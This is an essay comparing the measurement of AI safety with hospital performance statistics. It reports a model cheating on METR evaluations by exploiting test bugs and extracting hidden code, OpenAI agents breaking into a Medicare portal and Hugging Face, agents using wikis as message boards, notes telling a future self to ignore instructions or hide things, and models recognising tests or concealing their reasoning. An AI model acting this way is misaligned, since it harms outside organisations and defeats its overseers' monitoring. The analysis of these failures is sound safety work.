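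A different defence of the index is that the Future of Life Institute publishes it to put pressure on companies' reputations, and such publicity can work even if the grades are imprecise, as England's star ratings for hospitals did with waiting times. But it works only on what the grades cover, and reviewers can see companies' disclosures and written policies much more easily than the harm their models do.

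Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting what a model can do, how it behaves under attack and what its developer discloses as separate results, not as one safety score. Hospitals report infection rates, staffing and finances separately for the same reason, because a manager has to know which one needs fixing.

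## How can an AI safety score rise when the deployed system is no safer?

A developer can raise a safety score without making the system safer, in some of the same ways that a hospital can lower its mortality ratio without improving care. The developer can count failures differently, test on different cases, or look less hard for harm. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave more safely than it does in deployment, a problem that hospital mortality ratios don't have.

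### One set of test runs, three estimates

The best example of a counting rule changing a result comes from a test of capability. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Such estimates help evaluators judge whether a model has become capable enough to be dangerous, so a shorter horizon makes a model look safer.

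METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in its evaluation, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Its estimate for Sol depended on how it counted the runs with cheating.

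| How METR counts a run with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | beyond what the test can measure reliably |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the testers discard the cheating runs. Its horizon is shorter than 20 hours under the first rule and longer under the other two. Discarding the cheating runs also leaves only five runs to measure. Discarding Sol's left no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval.

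No rule for scoring runs in which a model cheats is clearly right. The model might have been able to do the work honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Hospital coders make a similar judgement when they decide whether a dying patient qualifies for a palliative care code. METR usually counts cheating as failure, so a model that cheats more gets a shorter time horizon and looks less dangerous, although cheating is itself a reason for concern.

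The rule can also change the ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that at 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At over 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

METR published all three figures and considers none of them robust. It still concluded that Sol had not reached the level of AI research ability that OpenAI's rules class as critical. It based this on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A reader who saw only the usual 11.3 hours would not know that METR had relied on other evidence.

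METR also revised its test in January 2026, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53 (METR, 2026). This took the total from 170 to 228 and the number of long tasks from 14 to 31. The revision was an improvement, because testers need long tasks to measure the strongest models. But a model's estimate can change between the two versions even if the model hasn't, just as many English trusts changed band with the move to HSMR+.

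### Better on the test, the same in use

A hospital that sends its dying patients to a hospice changes which deaths it counts. An AI safety score can mislead in a similar way if the test requests differ from the ones people make.

Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include published test questions. Yu and colleagues want benchmark designers to check for this contamination. Ulurmak and Kurban cite surveys warning that a model can seem better at handling new cases than it is if it has already seen the test, unless testers protect or renew the questions. LiveBench, a general test of ability, deals with this by drawing on recent sources, since a model can't have memorised a question written after its training ended.

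Developers also deliberately train models on requests like those in the tests, which is a normal part of making a model safer. Suppose people send a chatbot ten kinds of request equally often, it mishandles 10% of each, and a benchmark covers three of them. The developer trains the chatbot until it mishandles only 1% of those three. Its failure rate on the benchmark falls tenfold, but its failure rate across all ten kinds falls only from 10% to 7.3%. If the chatbot had only memorised the benchmark's questions, its failure rate in use would still be 10%.

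A buyer who sees only the score can't tell these cases apart. Testers could tell them apart by asking new questions of the same three kinds and some of the other seven. Yet Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of 210 safety benchmarks (34%) specify which risks they leave out.

Choosing which results to publish can also raise a score. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model on 500 prompts each, and all ten have a true failure rate of 5%. By luck alone, the best version will fail about 3.5% of the prompts on average. If the developer publishes only that result, the failure rate will look nearly a third lower than it is, and a second test would probably not reproduce the improvement. Readers rarely get the information they need to spot this. One study that Ulurmak and Kurban cite found that only 16% of 445 articles on benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when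 comparing models.

Contracts can also give a developer some control over outsiders' results. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on Sol. METR understood that they were checking for confidential material, and says it didn't change its conclusions or tone. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

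### Incidents that nobody noticed

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government emails to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff read the message the next day.

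OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

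If OpenAI had counted June's incidents in July, it would therefore have missed this breach, while a count in September would have included it, even though the agent's behaviour was the same. This is the surveillance bias that makes hospitals look worse when they scan more patients for clots.

OpenAI began searching its records widely after a more serious case. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company didn't know for a week. The totals then grew quickly. The counts below come, in order, from Quartz (2026), Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) and Inc. Russia.

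| When | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | 4 | Accounts on outside services that agents accessed during the Hugging Face attack |
| 16 September | 6 | Incidents in training and testing that OpenAI chose to disclose first |
| 26 September | more than 100 | Organisations that OpenAI had notified |
| 16 November | at least 80 | Incidents cited in a lawsuit by the state of California |

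These figures count accounts, incidents and organisations, and a single entry can cover many events, so they don't show that OpenAI's agents became 25 times as dangerous between July and September. One of the six September incidents consisted of 27 separate notes in which a model told its future self to ignore instructions. Some organisations received a notice only because OpenAI couldn't tell whether the information its agents had reached was meant to be public.

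Much of the growth came from more intensive searching. TechSpot reports that OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of records with roughly 7,000 specialised chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Outside researchers also found OpenAI's agents using a German programming wiki as a message board before the company disclosed this, and Fortune (2026) describes others who traced agents to more sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher.

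But the incidents are real despite the bias, and part of the increase probably reflects worse behaviour. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company had lacked sufficient security controls and that its models had become capable faster than it expected.

Anthropic says it searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no breach of an Australian government site (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). Finding nothing in a search that large is much better evidence than finding nothing without searching, but how much better depends on the share of incidents the search would detect, which outsiders don't know. If it detects half of incidents and there were two, it would miss both a quarter of the time.

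OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, and Kwon said this allowed it to tell the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. This is a clear improvement, but it will also add incidents to the count sooner. OpenAI could therefore fall in a ranking of developers by reported incidents because its monitoring improved.

The delay before discovery might be a fairer measure, but it can be measured only for incidents that someone eventually finds. OpenAI, for example, took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach and at least 29 more to report it. The average delay can look good while the incidents that are hardest to detect remain undiscovered.

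Ordinary chatbot use has the same problem. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes AI judges that read past conversations and found some faults that users apparently could not notice. A developer that relies on complaints would not count these faults.

The agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Counting such incidents therefore mostly measures how safely a company runs its research, and may be a poor measure of the safety of the product its customers use. A company grade that combines research safety and product safety could rise because the laboratory had become more careful, while the chatbot stayed the same.

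### Tests that a model can recognise

Researchers have found that leading models can often tell when they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in use, and more test runs won't correct the error. Mortality ratios avoid this problem because they are based on routine care, but inspections share it, which is one reason Keogh's teams returned to hospitals unannounced.

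A similar problem affects developers' monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can check this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. If a developer trained a model to stop writing suspicious thoughts, its monitors would raise fewer alarms whether the model had improved or had only learned to leave those thoughts out. METR therefore credits OpenAI for avoiding this kind of training.

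Alarms can also become rarer without the model behaving any better. Fortune (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests of Astra, the successor to Sol, the chain of thought revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour. Fewer alarms about Astra than about Sol would therefore be weak evidence that Astra behaves better.

METR finds Sol's visible faults reassuring because OpenAI caught and reported them, which suggests that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection.

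The second half of this argument is stronger than the first. Catching clumsy cheating doesn't show that a developer would catch careful concealment, just as a high positive predictive value doesn't show that an indicator finds most of the harmed patients. Some of Sol's faults were also attempts at concealment. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Sol left notes during training telling its future self to "be transparent only if asked". OpenAI found those notes, but nobody knows how many similar ones it missed.

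### Where the comparison with hospitals fails

AI testers can settle some disputes by repeating a test, which hospital statisticians can't do. If two laboratories disagree about a model's failure rate, they can send it the same prompts under the same settings and compare the replies. This works only while they have access to the model. OpenAI said in an updated statement about the Hugging Face attack, reported by Quartz, that it had deactivated and encrypted the model responsible and restricted further research access to it.

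Chance makes a hospital's mortality ratio imprecise because even a large trust has only a few thousand deaths a year. A popular chatbot has so many conversations that chance would hardly affect its rate of harmful ones, if someone could count them. But every user shares the same model, so a fault that would be confined to one ward in a hospital can affect people everywhere. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply once in 100,000 conversations. At ten million conversations a day, that is 100 dangerous replies, yet a test with 12,000 similar prompts would have an 89% chance of finding none.

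Models also change faster than official statistics could follow. The SHMI published in August 2026 covers patients discharged as early as April 2025. METR reported on Sol in late June, and within twelve weeks OpenAI had released its successor. An annual safety score would often describe a system that few people still used.

The most serious difference from hospitals is that AI has no shared coding standard. English hospitals disagreed about how to apply ICD-10, but they all used it. OpenAI invented its own categories for what its agents did, including "agent spam" for unwanted posts on other people's websites (Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026)). The company told Fried and Sabin that no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards exists.

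People can describe the same event in very different ways. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal described a "security vulnerability", the Australian agency rated the impact "low", and the chair of the parliamentary inquiry called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Until developers agree on what counts as an incident and how to grade it, differences between companies' incident counts mean very little.

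### Which hospital remedies would work for AI?

After Stafford, Francis asked for independent auditors to check hospitals' data before anyone relied on measures calculated from them. Such audits suit AI well because a developer's logs can record every command an agent runs, whereas hospital notes contain only what staff wrote down.

There are too many records for people to read them all, so OpenAI uses AI systems to pick out possible incidents, and human investigators then examine the evidence. As with patient safety indicators, auditors who read only the selected cases would not learn how many incidents the software had missed. Reading other runs at random would hardly help, because if one run in a million contained an incident, auditors would have to read about a million to find one. They could instead plant known incidents in the records and count how many the software caught.

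Outsiders have had limited access so far. OpenAI gave information about the Hugging Face attack to METR and Redwood, two research organisations. In a letter citing the *New York Times*, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) objects that OpenAI set the terms of their audit and provided data on only one week of the operation. In another letter, the Office of Representative Casar (2026) complains that OpenAI had not released the logs he requested in August.

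In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with the outside evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get unreleased models, source code, training and test data, and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests.

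This is much closer to an audit of the underlying records than METR's review of Sol was. But Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI may withhold material to protect security and intellectual property. OpenAI links the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it promised independent assessments of its safety controls. The Accord is a commitment by companies, not a law.

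AI testers could publish their methods as NHS England can publish its whole mortality model, except that they have to keep their prompts private so that developers can't train on them. They can publish how they count doubtful runs, how many attempts they allow and which risks they leave out, and METR's three estimates show how useful this is. A developer reporting incidents would also need to say how many runs it had searched, and how.

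Under the disclosure framework OpenAI announced in September, the company aims to publish a case within six business days if it needs no investigation and within 12 if it needs a minor one. Complex cases, which generally involve outside organisations, take longer, so any running total will be slowest to include the cases that matter most to outsiders. Employees can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues decide against disclosure, but the final decision stays inside the company.

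Using several measures helps most when the developer doesn't control all of them. A patient survey exposed the gap between English hospitals' official waiting times and what patients remembered. Independent researchers and the owners of affected websites can provide a similar check on AI incidents, and they sometimes find them first, as happened with the German wiki. Several benchmarks from one developer protect much less, since they may all contain requests the model was trained on.

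The hardest remedy to transfer from hospitals to AI is treating a bad result as a reason to investigate. California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of running dangerous tests without adequate protection, and OpenAI replies that the suit singles out one company for a risk that all large developers face. Both claims may be true. A court can reasonably punish poor safeguards, but if penalties depend only on the number of incidents a company reports, the easiest way to avoid them is to stop looking for incidents.

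A legal duty to report would reduce that temptation, but the rules in force in 2026 don't clearly cover many of these incidents. The European code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit either category. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed in the US wouldn't cover these events either.

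Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome this. A good rule would also require developers to search for incidents, so that a company reporting none would have to show how it had looked.
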